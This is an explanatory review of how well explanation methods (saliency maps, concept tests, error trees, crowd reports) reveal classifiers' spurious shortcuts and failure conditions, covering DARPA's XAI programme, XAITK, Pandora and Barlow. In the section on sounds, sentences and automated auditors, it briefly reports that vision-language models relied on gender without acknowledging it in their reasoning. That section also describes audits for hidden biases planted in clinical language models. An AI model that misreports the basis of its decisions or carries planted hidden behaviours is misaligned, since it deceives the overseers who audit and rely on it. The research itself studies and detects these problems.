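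The study also tested TCAV, the concept-based method from the earlier zebra example. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the maps.

### A watermark that carried no information

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) focused on false alarms. They trained networks on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs in three versions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Only networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similar data and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

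If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should receive much more relevance in networks for which it was informative during training than in those for which it was uninformative. But with all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average relevance in every kind of network. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's share of the relevance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar results.

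Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a part of the picture stands out, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the discovery of the watermark in the horse pictures. However, the researchers who discovered the watermark also confirmed their finding by editing pictures.

The experiment was limited to one type of network and the default settings of each method. It also left out the sign of the relevance, which might have shown whether a watermark counted towards "dog". The relevance in the third version is not necessarily all error. Those networks had never seen a watermark, yet their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the data where most of the marks were on dogs, so the mark probably did influence them. Even so, a reader could not have told from one network's maps whether the watermark was a shortcut or harmless.

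### When nobody knows what to look for

A map can expose a signal only if the image contains it. An X-ray without the tag has no tag pixels to highlight, however much the classifier relies on tags. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must be for the class linked to the signal. The other methods also depend on what the user chooses to examine. TCAV tests only the concepts someone supplies, and a list of influential training images reveals a tag only if the reader starts from a tagged image and notices that the influential images are tagged too.

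How much this matters depends on how common the signal is. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged photograph about 89% of the time. If only 1% had the tag, the chance would be about 10%. A reader who saw a tagged photograph would still have to recognise the problem, and relevance spread over a blurred background looks like ordinary use of context.

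Automating the choice of concepts helps only a little. One approach, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, its segmentation step isolated the tag in 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern results are difficult to interpret. A high score is supposed to mean that the reader gets no warning, but the gradient methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag on hand X-rays, which the study's own rule of thumb describes as weak similarity. The two classifiers' maps therefore differed on untagged images. The study still concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores do not establish this conclusion, but it may be right in practice, since an engineer with one classifier has no sound version to compare it with, and two sound networks could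 also produce different maps.

Better evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a classifier. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
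|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had not been warned, none of the explanation methods lowered the spurious classifier's rating below the middle of the scale. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower it by a point compared with giving no explanation. Among participants who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected the classifier. TCAV has an advantage in this test because it can score the signal the warning is about.

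### Information that readers cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected mainly that the three measures use a different similarity function for each kind of explanation, so the values for maps, concepts and training examples are not comparable. They also showed that the measures can miss an explanation's complete failure. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for artificial maps constructed to be ideal and 0.965 for artificial maps of pure noise.

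Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and has to decide whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. If the explanations contain no information about this, the second classifier can only guess. Cardozo and colleagues write its expected loss, in bits, as

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{spurious}}, E_{\text{normal}}) + \text{shortfall}$$

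The two E's are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The shortfall is the loss caused by the second classifier's imperfections. It was too large to ignore, so the published score is the second classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The ideal maps scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512.

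The main test used 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each signal, trained on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from 70 models of each kind, then classified explanations from the other 30 of each.

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
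| Integrated Gradients maps | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Influential training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

Every score is above chance. For the 3D shapes, the maps revealed spurious models almost perfectly, even on images that lacked the signal and came from classes that had never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no sign of a defect in these maps.

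This qualifies the 2022 result but does not overturn it. The explanations did contain information about an absent signal, but the second classifier could use it only because it had been trained on explanations from 70 models with the same defect. A hospital with one classifier and an unknown fault has no such collection. It is also unclear what information the second classifier used. On images unrelated to the signal, the ideal maps were identical for both kinds of model and scored 0.492, so the real maps must have differed in some other way, perhaps as a side effect of training on altered images.

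*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found a similar gap between what an explanation contains and what a reader gets from it. A language model, standing in for a human reader, had to judge from sparse autoencoder features whether a network had been trained on toxic comments. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the language model did not fully use it.

### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

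Planted defects are unusually clear-cut, so a test on ordinary errors is a useful comparison. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers pictures that an ImageNet classifier had got wrong, along with the correct labels, and asked which of five labels the classifier had given instead. Some workers also saw five saliency maps made with three methods. If the maps explain the classifier, these workers should guess better than the others.

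In two experiments involving 150 workers in total, workers guessed less accurately with the maps than without them. In the first, with 200 pictures and 1,800 answers, they were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. However, most of them took part in both conditions, and the two conditions used different pictures. The second experiment corrected both problems. With 200 new pictures and 2,000 answers, workers were right 63% of the time with maps and 73% without.

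The drop in accuracy depended on the kind of error. In the second experiment, when the classifier had confused two things that look alike, workers' accuracy was 66% with maps and 84% without. When it had apparently relied on context, such as predicting "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one, their accuracy was 41% with maps and 59% without. When it had focused on only part of the object or on another object in the picture, workers did slightly better with maps, but not significantly.

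The study's design may partly explain this result. The four wrong options were random labels from a list of 1,000, so a worker who looked for the most similar object would often find the answer without help. Maps that cover up to 80% of the picture could interfere with that search. The workers also saw all five maps at once, so the study doesn't show whether a single good map would have helped.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. As a control, some were given maps showing only what stands out in the image, computed without the classifier. They did worse than participants who had no maps. If attribution maps also largely show what stands out, as Clark and colleagues found, they could mislead people in the same way.

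### Sounds, sentences and automated auditors

A planted shortcut can also be easy to find. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on recordings with and without a controlled correlation between two sounds. Their method collects the moments that explanations mark as important and groups them into recurring concepts for a person to check. It reliably uncovered the shortcuts, such as the use of laughter to predict applause. As with the grouping of relevance maps for the horse photographs, the person does not have to pick the right example.

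Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can name a cue in their written reasoning. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tested this on two familiar correlations. All the models often acknowledged using the surroundings when sorting landbirds from waterbirds. None acknowledged using gender, although many mentioned it, when judging whether celebrities had blond hair, which is more common among the women in the dataset. A reader who relied on these statements would learn only about the surroundings, the less sensitive cue.

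Mentioning a misleading cue does not keep a model from being misled by it. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), adding a misleading text cue could make models both mention the cue more often and make more of the errors it was meant to cause.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to search for planted defects. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the language model could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions. In all three runs it found a reversed effect of age, which changed the predicted risk of death for 96% of the training patients. In another prediction model, it never found a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed predictions less and for only 18% of patients. A conventional audit script found both defects.

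Access to a model's internals does not always improve such audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that looked for biases planted in clinical language models. Three interpretability tools all helped it find biases about race. One of them was steering, which alters the model's internal activity, and it lowered the agent's success rate by 0.21 for biases about age.

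These results may depend on how the researchers planted the defect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hidden behaviours in such tests usually come from a narrow round of extra training, that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds these behaviours would also find ones that arose naturally. The same doubt applies to a tag pasted onto every X-ray of one class. A real hospital's tag would appear on some X-rays of every class, and the classifier would probably combine it with genuine signs of disease.

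## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and the testing tools that came from it

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA paid twelve teams to work on explanations and expected them to measure whether the explanations helped their users, which few researchers in the field do. Some of the resulting software is now among the department's tools for testing image-recognition models.

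### What the analyst should know

David Gunning managed the programme and David Aha led its evaluation. Their paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describes the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's output and therefore needs to understand why the system produced it. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out items of interest from large amounts of video, images and text. Such software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which items to report.

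An ordinary classifier gives this analyst a label and a probability. DARPA wanted the analyst to also be able to say "I know when you'll fail" and "I know why you erred". These two statements match the earlier distinction between when a classifier fails and why, but the analyst has to foresee errors on inputs that nobody has labelled yet. DARPA also asked for "appropriate trust", so an explanation would fail if it made people trust the system more regardless of whether the system was right.

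The programme had three technical areas, according to the website of XAITK, the toolkit that came out of it. In the first, eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces for presenting explanations. In the second, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) studied the psychology of explanation. The third was evaluation, which DARPA assigned to the Naval Research Laboratory.

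Eight of the eleven developer teams worked on data analytics, mostly classification, and six worked on autonomous systems such as simulated drones (three teams did both). The Raytheon BBN team matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could give wheels and handlebars as the reasons for labelling an object a bicycle. Texas A&M trained simple, readable models to imitate deep networks. Rutgers explained a classifier's decision by showing people a few well-chosen training images.

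The psychologists started with the existing research, which is covered in a long review written for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). In the IHMC team's account, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which then affects how well the user performs and how much they trust the system. The team proposed measuring each of these separately, because a user can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system.

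### How the evaluation changed

For the first round of tests, in 2018, the Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template with four conditions:

| Condition | System | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | Explainable | For every decision |
| Partial explanation | Explainable | Some parts left out |
| Without explanation | Explainable | None |
| Control | Best ordinary system | None |

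Comparing the first and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the third and fourth indicates whether a team gave up performance to make its system explainable. Without the control, a team could report a large benefit from explanations even if its system was worse than the one the analyst already had.

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, originally planned for teams to choose their own test problems in the first phase and then compete on common problems in the second. The programme dropped the common problems. This let the teams explore more kinds of task, but nobody can use the results to rank the eleven approaches, because they were tested on different tasks. For example, one method helped people answer questions about photographs, while another helped them supervise a drone.

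Gunning, Vorm and colleagues looked back on the programme in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (2021), published in Applied AI Letters. They count about 12,700 participants in the teams' user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900, and about 10,800 took part unsupervised. The evaluators also developed a scoring system for the design of these studies. A high score means that a study could give a sound answer about an explanation, whatever that answer is.

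The managers report that the programme clearly failed to deliver one item in the 2017 plan, a computational model of explanation in the form of working software. Such a model might have let developers estimate how people would respond to an explanation without running a new user study after every change.

The programme found that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of reading the explanations could cancel the benefit. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong, and no single kind suited every user.

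### Guessing what the classifier will say

The Rutgers team tested the claim about errors directly. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 631 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 150 photographs, each with two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which category a "robot" would choose. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Participants never learned whether they had guessed correctly. The classifier was right on 50 photographs and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true category and the classifier's mistaken one.

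Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson and looks for the examples from which a learner would infer what the classifier does. It tries out candidate lessons on a simulated learner. Each lesson contains two training images from each of the two categories. Let u measure how well the photograph fits the pair from the category that the classifier chose, and v how well it fits the other pair. The probability that the simulated learner agrees with the classifier is

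$$P(\text{agreement}) = \frac{u}{u + v}$$

Suppose the classifier has labelled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. If the photograph fits the chosen flagpole pictures three times as well as the barn pictures, the simulated learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.75. Yang and colleagues called a set of four examples helpful if this probability was above 0.8. They built the simulated learner from the same network as the classifier, so the method works only to the extent that people judge similarity as the network does.

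Some participants also saw saliency maps. The researchers hid random parts of each image in 1,000 different ways and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, m_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Here m is a mask, with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. The classifier's probability for the category when it sees the masked image is g. If a mask that shows only the roof gives 0.6 and one that shows only the wall gives 0.2, the roof scores 0.75 and the wall 0.25. This is essentially RISE, an existing method.

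The experiment's 15 conditions varied the category names, examples and maps. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps.

| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Foresaw the classifier's errors | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Foresaw its correct answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

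Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to give the same answer they would, an assumption Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They were especially bad at predicting its errors on familiar categories, where the right answer was obvious to them.

The explanations helped people foresee errors but also made them more suspicious of correct answers. With explanations, participants expected 21.1% of correct answers to be mistakes, compared with 14.7% without them. In both groups, people predicted a mistake slightly more than twice as often when the classifier was wrong as when it was right. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from people expecting more mistakes in general, rather than from being better able to tell which answers were wrong.

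The separate effects of maps and examples support this reading. Judging by the regression results, maps raised the odds of predicting a mistake by a factor of about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and 1.8 when it was right. Compared with random examples, helpful ones improved people's predictions when the classifier was right but had no significant effect when it was wrong.

The overall improvement also depends on the unusual mix of photographs, two thirds of which the classifier got wrong. If the same rates held for a classifier with 95% accuracy, people would predict its answers correctly about 83% of the time without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations would improve people's predictions overall only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of images. They could still be useful if missing an error does much more harm than an unnecessary check. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues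 warn more generally that traditional ways of measuring how well people predict an AI's behaviour can give misleading results.

### An agent with no rule to explain

Charles River Analytics, another of the eleven teams, had trouble with the AI itself. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually completed most or all of the first level and appeared to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which they could check by removing the enemy and seeing whether the agent still went west.

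The agent did not respond consistently to such changes. After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the explanation software. They removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the game had no enemies left. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule that an explanation could describe. Someone who had only watched it play would probably have formed a convincing but false account of how it avoided enemies.

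The team met a related problem with image classifiers. If a classifier misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing. But the classifier's input consists of pixels, not properties such as clothing colour, so Druce and colleagues fitted a separate causal model that relates those properties to the output. Such a model usually finds many changes that would have altered the result, and they know of no general way to pick the one a person would care about. They illustrate this with a philosopher's example in which people blame the gardener for flowers that died because nobody watered them, although the Queen of England could have watered them too.

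In their final user study, people with moderate experience of the strategy game StarCraft II could hand half their troops to an AI helper. Participants often had badly wrong assumptions about the helper, many of which came from playing against the AI in commercial games. After explanations, they understood better when the helper would do well and scored higher in the game. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version of the study used a more complex scenario, and an hour was not enough to explain the helper's behaviour to people without a background in AI.

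### From the programme to a test bench

DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, said the final delivery would be a library of software modules. XAITK (the Explainable AI Toolkit) is a searchable collection of such software. Its most developed part may be a package for saliency maps, which Hu, Tunison and colleagues built at the software company Kitware and described in *Xaitk-Saliency* (2023). Like LIME, the package hides parts of an image and needs only the model's outputs. Because its maps are computed from those outputs, they depend on the network's upper layers, unlike maps from Guided Backpropagation.

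The package is for data scientists, researchers and engineers. However, in a talk recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, the computer scientist Simone Stumpf recalled that the programme's original vision in 2016 included explanations for people with little knowledge of AI.

Hu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models detect aircraft equally well on test images, but one of them uses the aircraft's shadow. A saliency map might reveal this before the model is used on an aircraft without a shadow. In their real comparison, they used two detectors, which draw boxes around objects and assign each box a class. Both were trained on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 drone photographs, and had mean average precisions of 30.8 and 25.9. On sample images, one detector's saliency maps for pedestrians highlighted the head and feet, and the other's highlighted the torso.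 The researchers did not test whether relying on either set of body parts caused errors, and they cite evidence that saliency maps can mislead.

The Pentagon has since included the package in its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of tools for testing AI models. The tools share a common format for models, datasets and measurements, so a tester can combine them. Another of the tools, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), degrades images in steps, for instance with blur or noise. A tester can use NRTK to find the point at which a model begins to fail, and XAITK to see how the saliency map changes as the images degrade.

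### Blur, noise and 26 drone photographs

A worked example in the documentation of NRTK combines the two tools on 26 photographs from VisDrone and a detector of the YOLO family:

1. Blur every photograph at five strengths, the weakest of which leaves it almost unchanged.
2. Separately, add five levels of salt noise, which sets a random share of the pixel values to their maximum.
3. Run the detector on every version and plot its mean average precision against the strength of the change.
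4. Compute saliency maps for the detections in every version, and compare them.

Precision fell sharply with both kinds of damage. The program's log also records how often the detector found nothing at all:

| Blur width in pixels | Photographs with no detection | Share of salt noise | Photographs with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 25% | 0 |
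| 31 | 6 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 41 | 6 | 50% | 3 |

The guide then interprets the saliency maps for a single photograph. Under blur, the detector still found a large object with almost the same confidence, and the highlighted area clustered more tightly on it. With a little noise, the confidence dropped sharply and the highlighted area moved to places with pedestrians. With more noise, it moved near the top right and then to the top left. The guide concludes that blur has "little to no impact" on detection and that the model is highly sensitive to salt noise.

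The conclusion about blur does not hold for the whole set of 26 photographs. The detector found nothing in 6 of them at the strongest blur, compared with 3 at the strongest noise. These counts do not measure accuracy, since a detection can be false, but they show that a single photograph can be misleading. The guide suggests that the detector still found the object in this photograph under blur because the object was large.

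The wandering maps are also weak evidence because each one comes from only 150 random masks. According to checkmaite's *XAITK Tutorial*, the manual for a framework that runs several JATIC tools, a reasonable map may take 1,000 masks or more, and small objects need more than large ones. With too few masks, areas that happened to be visible at the same time as the object can look important. This may explain the spots in the corners, and a second run with different random masks would help to check.

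Another possible cause is that the code matches each detection to the labelled object it overlaps most, without requiring a minimum overlap. The maps at different noise levels may therefore explain different detections, in which case the detector did not shift its attention.

Even this example, with only 26 photographs, needs a lot of memory and computation. NRTK's recommended minimum is 32 gigabytes of memory. Making the maps takes about 36,000 runs of the detector with 150 masks for each version of each photograph, and would take about 240,000 with 1,000 masks.

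The checkmaite tutorial therefore advises testers to use XAITK on a few interesting images, such as those on which two models disagree or an attack has succeeded, and adds that the maps generally need human judgement. A tester who follows this advice must first find the failures by other means. The tools then produce curves and pictures, from which a person still has to work out the conditions under which the detector fails.

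## Pandora, Barlow and descriptions of the conditions under which a model errs

One way to find the conditions under which a model errs is to train a second model, usually a decision tree, on inputs marked as the first model's successes or failures. A decision tree sorts inputs by a short series of questions, such as "does the picture contain a kite?". Inputs that reach the same leaf of the tree have the same answers, so the questions and answers leading to that leaf describe them in words. Researchers at Microsoft built two systems on this idea, Pandora in 2018 and Barlow in 2021.

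### A caption from three models

Nushi and colleagues applied Pandora to a system that writes captions for photographs. It consists of three models that work in sequence:

1. A visual detector picks words that fit the picture from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a confidence.
2. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 likely sentences.
3. A reranker compares the sentences with the picture and chooses one.

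The detector gave "snowboard" a confidence of 0.96 and "skis" 0.71 for a photograph of a snowboarder. The language model still rated a sentence about a man on skis as more likely than one about a snowboard, but the reranker corrected this. If the caption had been wrong, any of the three models or a combination of them could have been at fault, and the caption alone would not have shown which.

People judged whether the captions of 1,000 photographs would work as descriptions for a visually impaired person, and found 57.8% satisfactory. Pandora's trees predict this verdict from four sets of features, which Nushi and colleagues call views.

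| | Supplied by people | Recorded from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Objects and activities that the caption should mention | Objects and activities that the detector reported |
| Components | Share of the detector's words that were right, share of sentences that made sense, whether any of the top ten captions was good | Confidence scores of the three models |

Only the features in the right-hand column are available when the system captions a new photograph. Pandora also uses the objects in the photographs to sort them into 30 groups, such as kitchens or baseball, and fits a separate tree to each group.

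Some of the conditions Pandora found came from errors by the detector. When the detector reported a kite in a baseball scene, the caption was usually wrong. It also reported a cat in 20% of the photographs although only 3.8% contained one, and "cat" was among the most informative features for predicting failure. Captions of kitchens often failed when someone in the picture was standing, but this had more to do with the readers, who preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking.

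The next table gives the trees' accuracy on photographs left out of the fitting.

| View | One tree for all photographs | One tree per group |
|---|---|---|
| Content, from people | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Components, from people | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Content, from the system | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Components, from the system | 67.8% | 78.0% |

A single tree over content is hardly more accurate than always predicting "satisfactory", which would be right 57.8% of the time. A single tree over the components does better, which suggests that the state of the components is a more general sign of failure than the subject of the picture. For comparison, the people who judged the captions agreed with the majority verdict 84.1% of the time.

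The trees for separate groups score much higher, partly because of the grouping itself. In the vegetable group every caption was satisfactory, so its tree scores 100% without any splits. Nushi and colleagues list ten of the groups formed from people's descriptions. Always predicting the more common verdict in each group would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the content trees. Groups average only about 33 photographs, so the figures for single groups are uncertain.

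### Features that nobody had to label

Pandora needs a list of what is in each picture, from people or from a detector. An ordinary image classifier provides no such list. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) introduced Barlow, which takes the features from a separate, adversarially robust network. Training such a network means solving

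$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

For each training image x, the inner step searches for the altered image x′, within a distance ρ of x, on which the network h has the largest loss ℓ. The outer step trains the network as usual, but on the altered images instead of the originals. Earlier research had found that people can recognise the patterns neurons respond to more easily in robust networks than in standard ones.

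For each neuron, Barlow shows a person the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more, which exaggerates the pattern it responds to. For one neuron, the heatmaps covered the bodies, tails and faces of monkeys, and only the altered images made it clear that the neuron responded to limbs and tails.

The classifier under test may be a different network from the one that supplies the features. In that case, the features describe the pictures but may not be part of how the classifier works.

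Barlow then analyses one class at a time. To study missed purses, it takes all images with the label "purse"; to study false alarms, it takes all images that the classifier called a purse. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about the errors and fits a tree with at most three levels of questions. For a leaf C within such a group S,

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{images in } C}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}$$

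For purses, the most informative test was whether a neuron that responds to buckles was active. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training images per class.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle neuron weakly active | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Buckle neuron strongly active | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
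| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |

The classifier is right on most images in both leaves, so a tree judged by its accuracy would predict success for every purse and would not help explain the failures. Singla and colleagues instead rank leaves by error rate times error coverage, which is 0.27 for the purses without an active buckle neuron and 0.08 for the others.

This leaf is a useful description but a poor alarm, since 358 of its 615 images are classified correctly. Singla and colleagues write that the explanations are meant to guide engineers and "not to predict failure". The engineer still has to judge whether the cue is a legitimate sign of the class. A buckle is a legitimate sign of a purse, though the classifier may give it too much weight. A dog collar is not a sign of any breed, yet the classifier's predictions of "Rhodesian Ridgeback" were wrong 20.9% of the time overall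 and 31.8% of the time when the collar neuron was weakly active.

A leaf includes images that the classifier got right, so Barlow avoids the problem that Johnson and colleagues' students had when they wrote failure hypotheses from groups that were mostly errors. Two uncertainties remain. The word "buckle" is someone's interpretation of what a neuron detects, and purses without a visible buckle may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being smaller in the picture. The researchers also measured the error rates on the classifier's training images, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. A careful engineer would collect new photographs of purses with and without buckles and compare the error rates.

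### What crowd workers and engineers made of the features

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 312 workers described 1,200 visualised features, nearly all of which received five descriptions. More than 800 features had average ratings above the middle of the scale for both ease of understanding and confidence in the description. Workers found the heatmaps the most useful part. These ratings do not show that the descriptions were right.

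The second study involved 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, who imagined that their team was about to release an ImageNet classifier. Each spent an hour on the study and inspected the trees for two groups of images. The first group was chosen from five whose features the crowd workers had found easy. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could do so for both groups. One noticed that a feature for seat belts seemed to detect hair. They most often proposed collecting more data, but the study did not test whether this would reduce the errors.

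The classifier that Singla and colleagues inspected was also an easy case, because it was itself adversarially robust. They counted the classes with at least one leaf that had an error rate more than ten percentage points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the errors. With the robust classifier, at least 79% of classes had such a leaf, whatever the type of tree. With a standard classifier, at least 60% did for most types of tree, but 21% did when the tree asked a single question about false alarms.

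Microsoft also turned the idea of an error tree into a tool called Error Analysis. According to Microsoft's *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities* (2021), the tool began as a research project in 2018, and the Mixed Reality group helped add it to the company's internal infrastructure in 2019, before the public release. It later became part of a larger dashboard in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tree in which a deeper red means a higher error rate and a fuller node means higher error coverage. Users can also choose one or two features and see the error rate for each combination of values.

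The Azure documentation describes splits on input features, which suits tabular data. The announcement gives the example of a self-driving car's recognition model in darkness and snow, but splitting on those conditions would require someone to first record the light and weather for each image. Barlow's robust features were meant to remove that step.

### Asking people why a model failed

People can also describe failures without choosing from a fixed list of features. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that detects with over 99% accuracy whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. They showed some of its errors to crowd workers and collected 163 short reports on why it might have failed, for example because the glasses had no rims. Their software, Deblinder, extracts common phrases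 from the reports and places similar ones close together on a map, so a developer can group related reports into a failure hypothesis.

Such a hypothesis needs testing because the workers saw only errors and guessed at the reasons. The people with clear frames, for example, may all have been wearing their glasses low on the nose. With Deblinder, a developer can address the first problem by searching for new photographs of people with clear frames and running the classifier on them, and the second by darkening the frames in a photograph and checking whether the prediction changes.

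Ten people with experience in machine learning tried Deblinder. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. Their agreement is weak evidence about the classifier because all ten worked from the same 163 reports.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence. Cabrera and colleagues added 673 web photographs of people with clear glasses or covered faces to the training data. In almost every comparison, this improved the classifier more than adding 644 web photographs found with general searches for people with and without glasses. The benefit shrank as the original training set grew. They measured improvement on the whole test set, so the result does not show whether the added photographs removed the errors on clear frames in particular.

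Reports can cover failures that Pandora's features would miss. If they come from the users of a released system, they can also cover situations absent from the test data. However, a developer has to read and test them, whereas Pandora computes its error rates automatically.

### Declining the least confident predictions

A system can warn about a single new input without describing the conditions under which the classifier errs. When the classifier's confidence is low, the system can decline to answer and pass the input to a person. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong. If the system withholds the 200 least confident predictions and these contain 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain among 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Withholding 200 predictions at random would leave the error rate at about 10%.

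Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such a system with one that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. If a is the classifier's ordinary accuracy and c is the share of inputs it answers, the accuracy under this perfect order is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

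In the example, a is 0.9 and c is 0.8, so a perfect order would leave no errors, and the gap is five percentage points. Better calibration does little to close this gap, because rescaling the logits hardly changes the order of the confidences, and that order determines which predictions the system declines. Of the methods Rabanser and Papernot tested, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reorders the predictions.

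Confidence is good at detecting errors when conditions stay the same. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified 7.1% of the test images. A wrong prediction had lower confidence than a correct one about 92% of the time. With a cut-off designed to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, a closely related score accepted 85% of the test images, and only 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. By contrast, rejecting every purse with a weakly active buckle neuron would reject 47% of the purses and lower the error rate from 31% to 21%. The two classifiers face tasks of different difficulty, but descriptions this coarse are clearly not designed for choosing which predictions to accept.

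### Words that a sentiment classifier misjudged

Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, built descriptions that do work as warnings of likely errors, and compared them with the classifier's own confidence. The classifier labelled short texts as positive, negative or neutral. It was trained on more than seven million examples, many labelled automatically from their emoji or hashtags, and correctly classified only 46% of the tweets in a public test.

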